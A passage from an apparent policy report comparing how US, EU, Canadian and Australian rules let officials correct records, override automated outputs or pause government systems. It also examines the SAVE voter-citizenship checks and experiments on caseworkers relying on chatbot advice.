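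The Illinois General Assembly's bill *HB3567* is more exact about override. It defines meaningful human review as control by trained people who understand the system's risks and have the authority to approve, deny or modify any decision the system recommends or makes. This meets two of the conditions for effective oversight described earlier: the power to change the result and the knowledge to judge it. A statute can do little to secure the others, such as caseworkers being alert.

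### Who may stop a system

Article 26 of the AI Act also requires deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider and the national authority that polices such products. The threshold for suspension is fairly low, which is appropriate if the expected harm is large. But the duty falls on the department that chose the system and would pay for the interruption. The article does not specify which official in the department is responsible or what test must be met before use resumes. The national authority can investigate and eventually restrict the system or have it withdrawn, which adds some outside pressure.

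This duty will also start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and later for some old ones. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply. The delay matters more in government, where old systems are a large part of the problem, than it would for a company that replaces its software every few years.

Data protection authorities can act sooner, because GDPR article 58 already lets them temporarily or permanently ban any processing of personal data that breaks the regulation, whether or not the software uses AI. Of the powers described here, this comes closest to an independent backup power to pause, but its reach is limited. An import program that inserts false employment dates probably breaks the GDPR's accuracy requirement. A program that uses accurate data but applies the benefits statute incorrectly is a harder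 case, and a data protection authority may not want to decide what the statute means.

The 2026 changes to the AI Act allow deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity so that they can detect and correct bias. This may help officials, because an agency that is not allowed to record who belongs to a minority would otherwise struggle to discover that its risk scores are biased against that minority.

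Canada's directive focuses mainly on the start of a system's life. It makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible for the impact assessment and the other safeguards, unless the department's head names someone else. The head must approve systems at the third level, and the Treasury Board must approve those at the fourth. The department must monitor results and, at the higher levels, have a backup plan in case the system becomes unavailable. A backup makes a pause less disruptive, but the directive doesn't specify an error rate or other event that requires anyone to order a pause, so the decision depends on the judgment of the officials who approved the system.

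M-25-21 gives American agencies a clearer order. If a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices, the agency "must safely discontinue" it. If a high-impact system performs badly, the agency must have a plan to stop using it until the problem is fixed, and must stop for good if it cannot adequately reduce the risks. This amounts to a pause with a basic test for resuming use. Compliance and performance are separate triggers, since a system can make bad decisions despite complete paperwork, or be accurate but lack a finished impact assessment.

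Each agency also has a chief AI officer, who can waive a minimum practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must publish a summary. The National Archives is stricter and lets its chief AI officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", as the National Law Review reports.

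The chief AI officer has the awkward job of both promoting AI in the agency and overseeing compliance with the safeguards. A different official, at the "lowest appropriate level", signs to accept the risk of each use, and OMB encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the programme's results. Every high-impact system therefore has a named official, much as the 1973 committee wanted. That official agreed to let the system run, but M-25-21 does not specify who must turn it off.

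### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. An agency that was not ready could stop the use, seek a waiver, or decide that the use had never been high-impact. The last option was likely to be the easiest.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how agencies responded in different ways. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The State Department retired one high-impact pilot, although a spokesperson said it had decommissioned none. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short of requirements, but gave no number. Its new public inventory of AI uses lists one high-impact entry, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

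Other agencies reclassified uses as no longer high-impact. The Department of Energy did so for its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did so for a records management system. These decisions may well be correct, since a records system seems unlikely to be a principal basis for many decisions about people. But they show how much depends on a classification that each agency makes for itself.

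Some uses continued without all the safeguards. FedScoop found that the EPA's one deployed high-impact use had not yet met every requirement. NASA said its only such use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventories and did not answer the reporters' questions.

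Waivers were rare, and most agencies did not mention them. The clearest example was for an Energy Department tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department's chief AI officer had waived the tool's independent review, even though the department classed the tool as not high-impact and it therefore needed no waiver. The low count is hard to interpret because an agency that relabels a use as not high-impact no longer has to request a waiver.

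FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the consolidated federal inventory lists about 3,600 uses, of which 12%, or some 430, were high-impact. Agencies determined that another 110 were not high-impact, although they belonged to a category presumed to be. That is about one exclusion for every four uses they accepted as high-impact. Many agencies justified the exclusion by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called that definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would prefer to ask whether the system is part of the decision-making process at all, which she thinks is much easier to settle.

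Friedler's test seems better for automated systems in welfare, where the output usually informs a person who then signs the decision. It would also cover many trivial tools, so an agency would need a quick way to exempt them. The present test can be read generously. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. OMB lists pre-employment screening among the uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact.

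About 9% of the inventory, or some 320 uses, had the status "retired". OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) applies the term to any use from the previous year's inventory whose development or use has since ended. That would include both a harmful system that an official stopped and a pilot that ran out of money, so the figure is not a count of pauses. Many agencies had also published their lists from January, before the deadline. Agencies have to list a retired use for only one year, so the public record of stopped systems becomes less complete over time. Nobody appears to have published a government-wide count of waivers, or of uses that agencies stopped for noncompliance.

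### Australia's secretary and the missing framework

Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 provides that the secretary of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the secretary's control. The law treats each result as the secretary's own decision, so the secretary is responsible for it.

A 2018 case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, shows why section 6A matters. A taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him off some interest. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Section 6A prevents that argument in benefits cases, so claimants have a decision to appeal against. British claimants can be left without one when new payroll data changes their Universal Credit award.

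Section 6A, which was in force throughout the Robodebt scheme, also puts all three powers within one person's reach. The secretary controls the program and so can stop it, and can review individual decisions without waiting for an appeal. However, the section specifies no event that requires the secretary to do either. It also comes close to the fiction that Thompson criticised, since the secretary legally makes millions of decisions but has personally read almost none of them.

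A separate statute, Australia's Privacy Act, covers correction. It requires agencies to take reasonable steps to correct inaccurate personal information, whether they find the error themselves or the person asks, and to respond to a request within 30 days. They must also take reasonable steps to notify other bodies covered by the Act to which they disclosed the information, but only if the person asks them to, so Ana would need to know that the housing office had a copy.

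Whether frontline staff can override an automated decision depends on the statute behind each programme. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission new laws, states that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. Some laws let an official substitute a new decision for the computer's. The note asks those commissioning such laws to work out whether a tribunal can review the substituted decision. If this is unclear, a claimant who gets a human decision could end up with fewer rights than one who gets the computer's.

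Parliament also checks new powers to automate. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), Senate committees look at whether a bill would let a computer make discretionary decisions, or would apply fixed criteria to cases that officials should decide on their merits. One example is deciding whether a person has made reasonable efforts. This check is useful for new bills, but it doesn't cover programs that Parliament authorised years ago.

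In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt recommended that the government consider legislation for a consistent framework on automation in government services (Recommendation 17.1). It said people should have a clear path to review, departments should explain in plain language where they use automation, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider a new or expanded body to monitor and audit automated decisions (Recommendation 17.2). Neither recommendation included a power for that body to stop a system.

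The government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and committed to developing a comprehensive legal framework (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Government Response*, 2023). It committed only to "considering" a new oversight body or wider functions for an existing one (iTnews, *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). The public consultation on a framework ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated decision-making reform*). In July 2026 the government again listed a framework among its priorities (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026).

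Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026, on 7 September 2026, during a dispute over an aged care assessment tool whose results staff could not override. The bill would implement both recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says it would require human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, openness about where agencies use automation, and a fast right to review. A machine-written summary in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), an entry on the parliament-tracking site OPAX, also lists a public register of systems and audits by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

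The bill's last recorded stage is its second reading, on the day Chaney introduced it. The government is unlikely to support the bill while developing its own, according to Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*. A smaller change is certain from 10 December 2026, when privacy policies must include key details about automated decisions, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains. This may help people discover that a computer decided their case, but it gives no official a new power to change the result.

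### The three powers compared

The table covers rules as they stand in December 2026. "Law" means binding legislation and "policy" means an instruction that binds officials.

| Jurisdiction | Correct a record | Override an output | Pause a system | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | The agency holding the record, then its head or a designated official on appeal, when the person asks (law) | No general frontline power. Agencies must verify matched data before cutting benefits (law) and offer human review of high-impact AI decisions where appropriate (policy) | The agency, when high-impact AI does not comply with minimum practices. The chief AI officer can waive a practice (policy) | The AI policy omits fixed-rule programs and names no official who must stop a system |
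| European Union | The organisation holding the data, when the person asks. The data protection authority can order it (law) | Human intervention in some solely automated decisions (law). Staff assigned to oversee high-risk AI, from December 2027 (law) | The data protection authority, when processing breaks the GDPR (law). The deployer, when high-risk AI may endanger health, safety or rights, from December 2027 (law) | The AI Act omits fixed-rule programs. National law can authorise automated decisions with other safeguards |
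| Canada (federal) | The institution holding the record, when the person asks. Federal recipients must correct their copies (law) | The official who makes the final decision at the two higher impact levels (policy) | The department's head or the Treasury Board approves higher-level systems before use (policy) | No specified event requires a pause. The computer can decide alone at the two lower levels |
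| Australia (federal) | The agency holding the record, when it finds an error or the person asks (law) | The secretary, who can review social security decisions (law). Frontline powers vary by statute. The 2026 bill would require override for high-risk decisions (proposal) | The secretary, who controls the social security programs (law) | No specified event requires a pause, and there is no general framework for automated decisions |

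## Administrative records on who can correct a wrong record

The US Privacy Act lets people ask a federal agency to correct its record about them. That right is hardest to use when other bodies have already acted on the record. A well-documented example is Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE). US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs this online service for other agencies. Benefit offices have used SAVE since the late 1980s to check immigrants' status. In 2025 DHS expanded it so that states could check the citizenship of everyone on their voter rolls. SAVE has since flagged tens of thousands of people as possible noncitizens, and many of them were citizens.

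### How a bulk query works

Few election offices used SAVE before 2025. They had to pay for each query, enter voters one at a time and supply an immigration number, which they rarely had (Friedman and Orey, 2026, *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*). SAVE also had no access to Social Security records, so it could not confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States. In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship, and the expanded SAVE went live on 22 May. A USCIS manager said the agency had tested and deployed it in two weeks, according to a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune.

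A state official now fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number, and uploads it to SAVE, which opens a separate case for each row and sends the details to the Social Security Administration (SSA). DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements “SAVE” Program* (2025) lists what comes back: whether the name, number and birth date match SSA's file, whether the person has died, and a letter for citizenship. The letter A means a US citizen, B means a foreigner who may work, and four other letters cover other groups. A day later the official can download the results and a list of rows SAVE could not process.

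Two government documents describe what happens when the letter is not A. According to the October 2025 assessment, SAVE generally has three steps: an automatic search, research by USCIS staff, and a request for more documents. Queries that use Social Security numbers stop after the first step because USCIS staff have no direct access to SSA's system. DHS's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025), a public notice from the same month, adds that SAVE does not prompt agencies to request further checks when they upload a list.

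In September 2026 the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, described a more careful process in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (Sauer, 2026). According to Sauer, if SSA's records match the voter but do not confirm that the person is a living citizen, SAVE searches 16 other federal systems, provided it has an immigration number for the person. An analyst then reviews any case those systems leave unresolved, using paper files if necessary. Both accounts may have been accurate at the time. The later one relies on a court document from April 2026, so USCIS may have added manual review after the first states received their results.

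Agencies could also skip checks under the old system. *Immigration Status Verification for Benefits*, an earlier report by GAO, Congress's audit office, tabulates how often they failed to request extra verification when SAVE called for it.

DHS stresses that SAVE "is not a database for immigration status and citizenship information", because it searches records that other agencies hold. A citizen who is wrongly flagged may therefore find nothing to correct in SAVE, since the faulty entry is in another agency's records. But USCIS keeps a record of each query and its answer for ten years, so a wrong answer can stay on file after the entry that caused it has been corrected.

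### Why citizenship records go out of date

SSA records a person's citizenship when it deals with that person, usually to issue a Social Security number. Fair Elections Center's *Eligible Voters at Risk* quotes the agency describing this information as a "snapshot" that does not provide definitive evidence of citizenship. Someone who came to the United States to work in 2009 might have received a number and the letter B within weeks. If she became a citizen in 2019 and never told SSA, her letter is still B. Older Americans may have no letter at all, because SSA began collecting citizenship data only in the 1970s.

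According to The Washington Times (2026), USCIS told Congress that its most common errors include those involving people born abroad as citizens who never obtained an official record of their citizenship, and immigrant children who became citizens automatically through a parent. Government files may still list those children as permanent residents (green card holders).

Unlike Ana's mistyped date, these entries were correct when recorded and became false later because of an event at another agency. SSA recorded the right letter in 2009, so an audit that compared its file with the original paperwork would find nothing wrong. Waiting for complaints is also a poor way to find such errors, because the person has no reason to think about her Social Security record until somebody uses it against her.

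A USCIS employee told Missouri officials that DHS's own files held some of the most accurate citizenship data, but that SAVE could not search them without an immigration number, which it could not always find.

### What the counts measure

Between May 2025 and September 2026, SAVE checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,300, according to the government's figures in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). In an earlier count, from spring 2026, SAVE had checked about 60 million names and flagged more than 25,000.

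The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the first systematic study of these flags on 7 December 2026. In the four jurisdictions with detailed data, at least one in five of the people flagged were citizens (Nissenbaum, 2026, *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*). The share was 22%, and the researchers thought the true figure was probably higher (Stella, 2026, *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*).

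If 22% held for the whole country, about 6,300 of the 28,635 flagged voters would be citizens. That is roughly one in 10,000 of the voters checked, so supporters can truthfully call SAVE extremely accurate even though about a fifth of its flags are wrong. A clerk who has to act on a list of flagged voters needs to know the share of flags that are wrong. The national estimate is rough because the four jurisdictions are not a random sample.

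Denton County, Texas, shows why any such percentage is uncertain. SAVE flagged 84 of its voters. Twelve proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not, and staff had registered them by mistake. That leaves 58 people whose status nobody had established. If $F$ is the number of people flagged, $c$ the number confirmed as citizens and $n$ the number confirmed as noncitizens, the share of wrong flags lies between

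$$\frac{c}{F} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{F-n}{F}.$$

For Denton, the range is 14% to 83%. The share is 46% among the 26 settled cases, but those cases may not resemble the rest. A noncitizen has little reason to answer a letter asking for proof of citizenship, and a citizen may not answer because they have moved or thrown the letter away.

Texas uploaded more than 18 million voter records to SAVE, which flagged 2,724 voters. ProPublica and the Tribune contacted the 177 counties that had flagged voters and got usable data from 97. They found at least 87 citizens across 29 counties, more than 5% of the flagged voters in their data. The share varied widely between counties. Six of the 11 flagged voters in Moore County were eligible, as were all three in Duval County.

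The figures for Travis County conflict. ProPublica and the Tribune reported that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship to the state's Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences. The Washington Times later put the number at 65, citing the county. The reports do not explain the difference, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either number.

Missouri's errors were easier to see because the state eventually issued revised lists. Boone County's list fell from 74 people to 33 (55%), and St. Louis County's fell from 691 to 133 (81%). These percentages can't be applied to whole voter rolls, because Missouri had searched only about 6,000 voters whose citizenship it already had reason to question, probably including many naturalised citizens. They also reflect SAVE's results before USCIS added passport data. Not everyone who stayed on the revised lists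 had been shown to be a noncitizen.

USCIS reports a much higher accuracy figure to Congress, which measures how often employees reached the right answer when they checked a case by hand. It fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025, and the agency lowered its target from 99% to 97%. The agency blamed more complex cases and the loss of experienced staff to buyouts. The figure does not cover the automatic search or measure the share of flagged voters who are noncitizens, so it does not contradict the 22%.

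The Washington Times inferred that the drop had caused thousands of citizens to be wrongly flagged, but that does not follow without knowing the number of manual checks. At 98% accuracy, 25,000 checks would contain 500 mistakes and a million would contain 20,000.

### What a flagged citizen has to do

In October 2025 the Texas secretary of state's office began sending counties lists of voters to investigate. It told counties to ask for proof of citizenship where they could not confirm it, and to remove voters who did not reply. The office had not checked the lists first because, a spokesperson said, it was not an investigative agency. It also did not tell counties to ask the Department of Public Safety, which requires proof of citizenship from anyone who registers to vote while getting a licence. Potter County asked anyway and quickly cleared three of the nine voters on its list. In counties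 that did not ask, a citizen in the same position could get a letter requesting proof that the state already had, and could lose her registration if she did not reply.

In November 2025, the Missouri secretary of state's office told clerks to bar voters flagged by SAVE from voting while it verified their citizenship. About 70 clerks from both parties objected, and the city of St. Louis did not change its voters' status, on its lawyer's advice. In early January, the office sent out shorter lists and told clerks to restore voters who had been flagged in error. By then, some citizens had been barred from voting for about two months.

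A citizen who wants to fix the problem completely may have to deal with three offices. The election office needs proof of citizenship, such as a naturalisation certificate, before its deadline. Providing that proof protects her registration but leaves the old letter in SSA's file, so she also has to ask SSA to update it. If the faulty entry is in an immigration record, she has to write to USCIS with proof of her identity and an explanation of the error. A request to see or contest a SAVE record must include a notarised signature or a statement under penalty of perjury.

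Under DHS's procedure, USCIS may refer her to whichever body holds the original record. Even if the wrong data came from another USCIS system, the SAVE staff contact that system's owner and recommend a correction. The power to correct records is therefore split among the bodies and system owners that hold them.

| Body | What it can correct | What it cannot correct |
|---|---|---|
| County election office | The voter's registration | Federal citizenship records |
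| State election office | The list of flagged voters it sends to counties | Federal citizenship records |
| SAVE staff at USCIS | The results they send to states | Source records, for which they can only refer the person or recommend a change |
| Social Security Administration | Its own citizenship entry | A state's list or a cancelled registration |

DHS's description of the process doesn't mention any way for a county clerk to send a voter's proof back to SSA. A voter whose clerk accepts her proof this year could be flagged again the next time the state uploads its roll.

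A wrong SAVE result can also reach other agencies without the voter's knowledge. Agencies that audit a programme may be able to see the SAVE results of the agencies that run it. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division in charge of SAVE, has said that the division refers flagged voters to DHS for possible criminal investigation. DHS investigators had received more than 20,000 names by March 2026. If a clerk restores a voter's registration, that does not withdraw the referral.

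USCIS has shown that it can correct results in bulk. In November 2025 it wrote to Missouri and four other states that some people it had flagged were citizens, and attached amended results, without those voters having to apply for anything. But Missouri's next lists still contained hundreds of errors. The state learned one of the reasons only because an official noticed that SAVE had classified the same voter as a noncitizen in October and later as a citizen, and the state asked about it. USCIS replied that it had gained access to passport records in between.

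### The government's defence and the lawsuit

The government's main defence is that SAVE does not remove anyone from a voter roll. The Solicitor General says it never reports that a person is not a citizen, only that federal records do not confirm citizenship, and that it then prompts the state to contact the voter. DHS's assessment is harder to reconcile with this because it lists the possible answers as "lawful status", "no lawful status" and "deceased". An official who reads "no lawful status" could reasonably think that the question of citizenship is settled.

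States make the final decision, but USCIS left verification to them, and Texas left it to county clerks, who had the least access to federal data. This is an example of what Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, because each office could say that another should have checked.

SAVE does confirm the citizenship of most voters without requiring anything from them, and it has found people whom staff registered by mistake. Utah ran more than 2 million records through it in an April 2026 audit and identified 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones. Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It’s Not as Big a Deal*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects little effect on how elections run and perhaps a small improvement in the rolls. The Bipartisan Policy Center similarly concludes that SAVE is useful as a first screen but performs poorly as the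 only test of citizenship. That seems right, so the harm depends largely on what officials do after SAVE flags a voter and before they make a decision.

The League of Women Voters and other groups sued over the expanded SAVE system in September 2025. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan first refused an emergency order because the groups had not shown irreparable harm. States then ran their voter rolls through SAVE, and some of the groups' members lost their registrations after SAVE wrongly identified them as noncitizens. In June 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set the expanded system aside in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Judge Sooknanan held that the system broke limits on sharing Social Security data and that the agencies had skipped the public notice the Privacy Act requires. She also found that the agencies knew the citizenship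 data were unreliable.

The lawsuit was a slow way to stop the system, as the order came 13 months after the launch. It also did not stop SAVE everywhere for long. In settling an earlier case, DHS had promised Florida and three other states access to the new features, and in July a federal court in Florida ordered it to keep that promise. DHS then ran parts of the expanded SAVE for those four states only.

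On 25 September the Supreme Court let the system resume while the appeal continues. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, but the majority reasoned that the June order also blocked inquiries about individual voters, which the law allows. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens, who might lose their registrations or have to prove their citizenship.

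The expanded SAVE was therefore available during the November 2026 elections while its legality was unsettled, and neither had changed by early December. The Bipartisan Policy Center has proposed using Help America Vote Verification instead, a service that SSA has run since 2004 to check new voters' details. It does not check citizenship now, but Congress could authorise it to. Stella reports that the center considers this potentially more accurate than SAVE and less exposed to political change. An advantage is that the same agency would hold the citizenship record and run the check. This would not fix the old entries by itself, because SSA would need to learn when somebody had become a citizen.

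### What a correction office would need

A named correction office could have prevented much of the trouble in Texas and Missouri if it had accepted evidence from officials as well as from the person affected. When Potter County found proof of citizenship at the Department of Public Safety, a clerk should have been able to send it to the office once. The voter would then not have had to repeat the work at SSA, or even know about the error.

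It makes sense for SSA to keep editing its own file, for the reasons given earlier about source agencies, but the correction office would also need the power to order a decision and to change SAVE's answer in the meantime. Without that power, the office, like the SAVE staff in the table, could only recommend changes to the owner of a source record.

Its deadline should depend on the decision that the record feeds. For voter records, thirty days may be fine in February but too long in late October, so the office could count back from the election and put the most urgent cases first. If an agency misses the deadline, the bar proposed earlier on using disputed entries should take effect.

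There should be a hold on adverse action until somebody has checked a flag, so that the voter stays registered. Based on the Bipartisan Policy Center's figures, at least 22 of every 100 flagged voters are citizens. Missouri's approach blocks all flagged citizens from voting in order to stop noncitizens, few of whom are likely to vote during the inquiry anyway. A hold does almost no harm between elections. It does more just before one, when it is better to check the flag quickly and give the voter a chance to show proof of citizenship at the polling place.

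Sending corrections to everyone who received a wrong answer should be technically feasible, because SAVE already logs who received each answer and when. The office could use that log to send the corrected answer to the state, the county, any auditors who had seen the case and the DHS investigators. Each recipient should have to confirm that it has changed its copy, so that the office knows the correction was made.

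Correcting SAVE's answer does not restore a registration that a county has already cancelled, so the office would also need to require a new decision on the registration. Missouri did this in January when it told clerks to reinstate the voters whom SAVE had flagged in error. Denton County's elections administrator removed people who missed the deadline but feared that some were citizens, who would need to be reinstated before they could vote in the midterms. The same duty should apply to errors that affect groups of people. When USCIS gained access to passport data, it could have rerun every earlier flag at once and sent each state the changes without waiting to be asked.

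Finally, the office should publish the number of flags, confirmed citizens, confirmed noncitizens and unresolved cases, and how long each correction took. Reporters and researchers have had to collect these numbers county by county. By October 2026, 101 election offices in 29 states had registered to use SAVE for voter checks, but the Bipartisan Policy Center had detailed data for only four jurisdictions.

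Even a complete count of complaints would miss citizens who never opened the letter, gave up, or found out only when they tried to vote. It would also miss noncitizens whom SAVE wrongly confirmed as citizens, who have no reason to complain. The office could estimate both kinds of error by sampling. A thorough check of 400 randomly chosen people with unresolved flags would show the share who are citizens to within about five percentage points. A sample of confirmed voters would have to be far larger, because errors among them are probably very rare.

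## Experiments on whether officials catch a system's mistakes

A frontline official is often the last person who can stop a decision based on a faulty record while agencies argue over who should correct it. Her power to override an output is useful only if she notices that the output is wrong. How often officials notice mistakes is hard to measure in ordinary casework because nobody has established which outputs were wrong. Researchers therefore choose cases with known answers, put mistakes into the system's advice and randomly vary who sees it.

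### How to score an override

Suppose four offices each decide 100 yes-or-no cases with help from an automated system. The system makes 10 mistakes in the North office, 10 in the South, 2 in the East and 20 in the West.

| Office | Wrong outputs | Overrides | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs wrongly overridden | Net accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 98% |
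| South | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 82% |
| East | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| West | 20 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 82% |

Net accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. Per 100 decisions, it is 100 minus the errors missed and the correct outputs wrongly overridden. Staff in the North and South both override 10% of outputs, but compared with the system alone, this produces eight more correct decisions in the North and eight fewer in the South. Staff in the East and West both override 2%. Those in the East catch every error, while 18 people in the West get a wrong decision. If a manager told all four offices to override at least 5% of outputs, staff in the East could comply only by wrongly overriding three correct outputs.

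An agency that only logs overrides can fill in one column of this table. To fill in the rest, someone has to recheck a random sample of cases, including those in which the official agreed with the system. Rechecking only the overrides would find correct outputs that officials wrongly changed, but not system errors that they accepted. The checkers also need to work from the evidence in each file, because past decisions are an unreliable guide to the correct outcome. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites an estimate that 44% of refusals in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, are incorrect.

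The table counts all errors equally. A wrongful refusal can leave a claimant unable to pay her rent, while a wrongful payment costs the agency money, so it makes sense to score the two separately.

### Caseworkers with an unreliable chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles, who help people apply for SNAP and other programmes but don't decide the applications. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules, based on mistakes that government auditors often find. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone. The other 94 saw a suggested answer with each question, presented as a chatbot's. The researchers had prepared these suggestions in advance, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100%.

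Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the questions right. On average, the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73% correct) raised this by 8 percentage points (p < 0.01), and the most accurate (96% to 100% correct) raised it by 27 points (p < 0.001).

Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. Gosciak and colleagues looked separately at 35 questions that had come with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants. Caseworkers who saw no suggestion got 38% of these right, those who saw a correct one got 73%, and those who saw a wrong one got about 19%. On the easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to 30%. Many caseworkers evidently gave up a correct answer they would have found on their own.

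These figures allow a rough calculation of how good a chatbot must be before it helps. If a share $a$ of its suggestions is correct, it improves accuracy on easy questions only when

$$85.4a + 29.7(1-a) > 75,$$

which means that $a$ must exceed about 0.81. On hard questions, where caseworkers alone were right only 22% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.17. A chatbot that is right half the time would therefore help with hard questions and do harm on easy ones. The threshold for easy questions is uncertain because it rests on only four questions. It also assumes that people follow good and bad chatbots equally often, but this is close to what happened. Caseworkers followed about 70% of suggestions by their own account, and their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04).

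Better models have not solved this problem. The best model scored 77% in October on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a separate test of SNAP questions. Models are probably more accurate on easy questions, but an agency would need to check this before showing suggestions to staff who already know the answers.

The caseworkers also rejected good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they still got only 65% of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". A very accurate chatbot would have scored better without the caseworkers. This gives some support for fully automating questions about rules, but much weaker support for removing the caseworker from a case like Ana's. In the experiment, the caseworker and the chatbot had the same facts about the client, whereas Ana's caseworker has a dismissal letter that the system lacks.

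### Trust in machines and trust in one's own opinion

Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice might have followed the same advice from a colleague. To show that people defer to machines in particular, an experiment has to compare how they respond to identical advice from both sources.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested in the Netherlands whether people are more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. Participants judged teachers using a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence in the file. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, 605 members of the public were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second study, with 904 people, found the same.

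The second study also varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype they hold. This is a serious problem for override, because officials who do this would correct the system's mistakes about some groups but not others.

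A third study, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm, and this time no selective adherence either. The study took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more careful. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways.

In an experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, Dutch police officers used a mock system that recommended where to patrol. They tended to follow its recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgement. An officer's good judgement may therefore protect the public from a bad recommendation, but if the officer and the system make the same mistake, the officer will not catch it.

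### Risk scores in bail and lending

Ben Green argues that agencies rely too much on human oversight, a view based partly on experiments he ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked Americans recruited online to estimate risks in real past cases. One group of 1,156 people estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would miss court or be rearrested, and another group of 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default. The researchers randomly varied whether and how participants saw a risk score from a machine-learning model.

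Accuracy ran from 0 (worst) to 1 (perfect). In the bail cases, people working alone averaged 0.750, people who saw the model's score averaged 0.774, and the model alone averaged 0.803. Seeing the score therefore improved people's accuracy by a little less than half as much as copying the model every time would have. They could not reliably tell how accurate they or the model had been.

Participants also used the model's estimate differently depending on the defendant's race. When it was higher than people's usual estimate, participants gave the two about equal weight for black defendants but gave the model only 12% of the weight for white defendants. Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions*, an earlier experiment on bail, found a similar bias. An agency that tested only the model for racial bias would miss this bias, which arises when people decide how much to trust the model.

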